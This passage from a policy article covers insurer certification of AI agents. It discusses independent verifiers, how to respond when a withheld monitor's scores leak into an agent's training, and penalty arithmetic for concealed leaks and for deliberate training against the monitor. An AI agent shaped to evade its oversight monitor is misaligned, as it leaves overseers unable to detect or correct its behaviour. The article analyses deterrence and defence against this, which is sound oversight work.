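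Government licences would help only if the licensing body stayed independent. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom designed the system of licensed verifiers, warns that evaluators who depend on AI laboratories for revenue may start approving whatever they see. The Center for Democracy & Technology also warns of capture in a September paper, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

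### What should follow a breach

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote that paper, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour unless other measures support them. An inspector may prove that the withheld monitor's scores reached the agent's training, but the contract has to specify the consequences.

The insurer should first suspend the certificate, because the agent has now trained on the withheld monitor's scores. It should also replace that monitor. The firm can then return to a version of the agent from before the leak or have the current version tested with the new monitor. These steps make sense even if the leak was an accident, because the agent learns the same thing either way.

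Fines need more care because they can discourage a firm from looking for its own mistakes. Suppose the firm discovers an accidental leak, and reporting it would cost $60,000 in new tests and delays. If the inspector has a 30% chance of finding an unreported leak, hiding it saves the firm money on average unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $200,000 ($60,000 / 0.3). If the contract also fined firms that reported leaks the same amount, hiding them would always be cheaper. So the insurer should charge a firm that reports a leak only for the repair and the new test, and fine only firms that conceal leaks.

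Deliberate training against the monitor requires a larger penalty. In the original example, this training saved the coding firm $36,440 a month in review costs, or about $437,000 a year. If an inspector has an even chance of discovering it within the year, the penalty has to exceed about $875,000 to make it unprofitable. With a one-in-five chance, that rises to nearly $2.2 million. Better inspections therefore let the insurer deter cheating with fines that a small firm could pay.

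SB 53, as passed, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. That might deter the coding firm, if the law applied to it, but it is a small sum for laboratories that have raised tens of billions of dollars. They would probably lose much more if a suspended certificate kept customers from using their newest agent.
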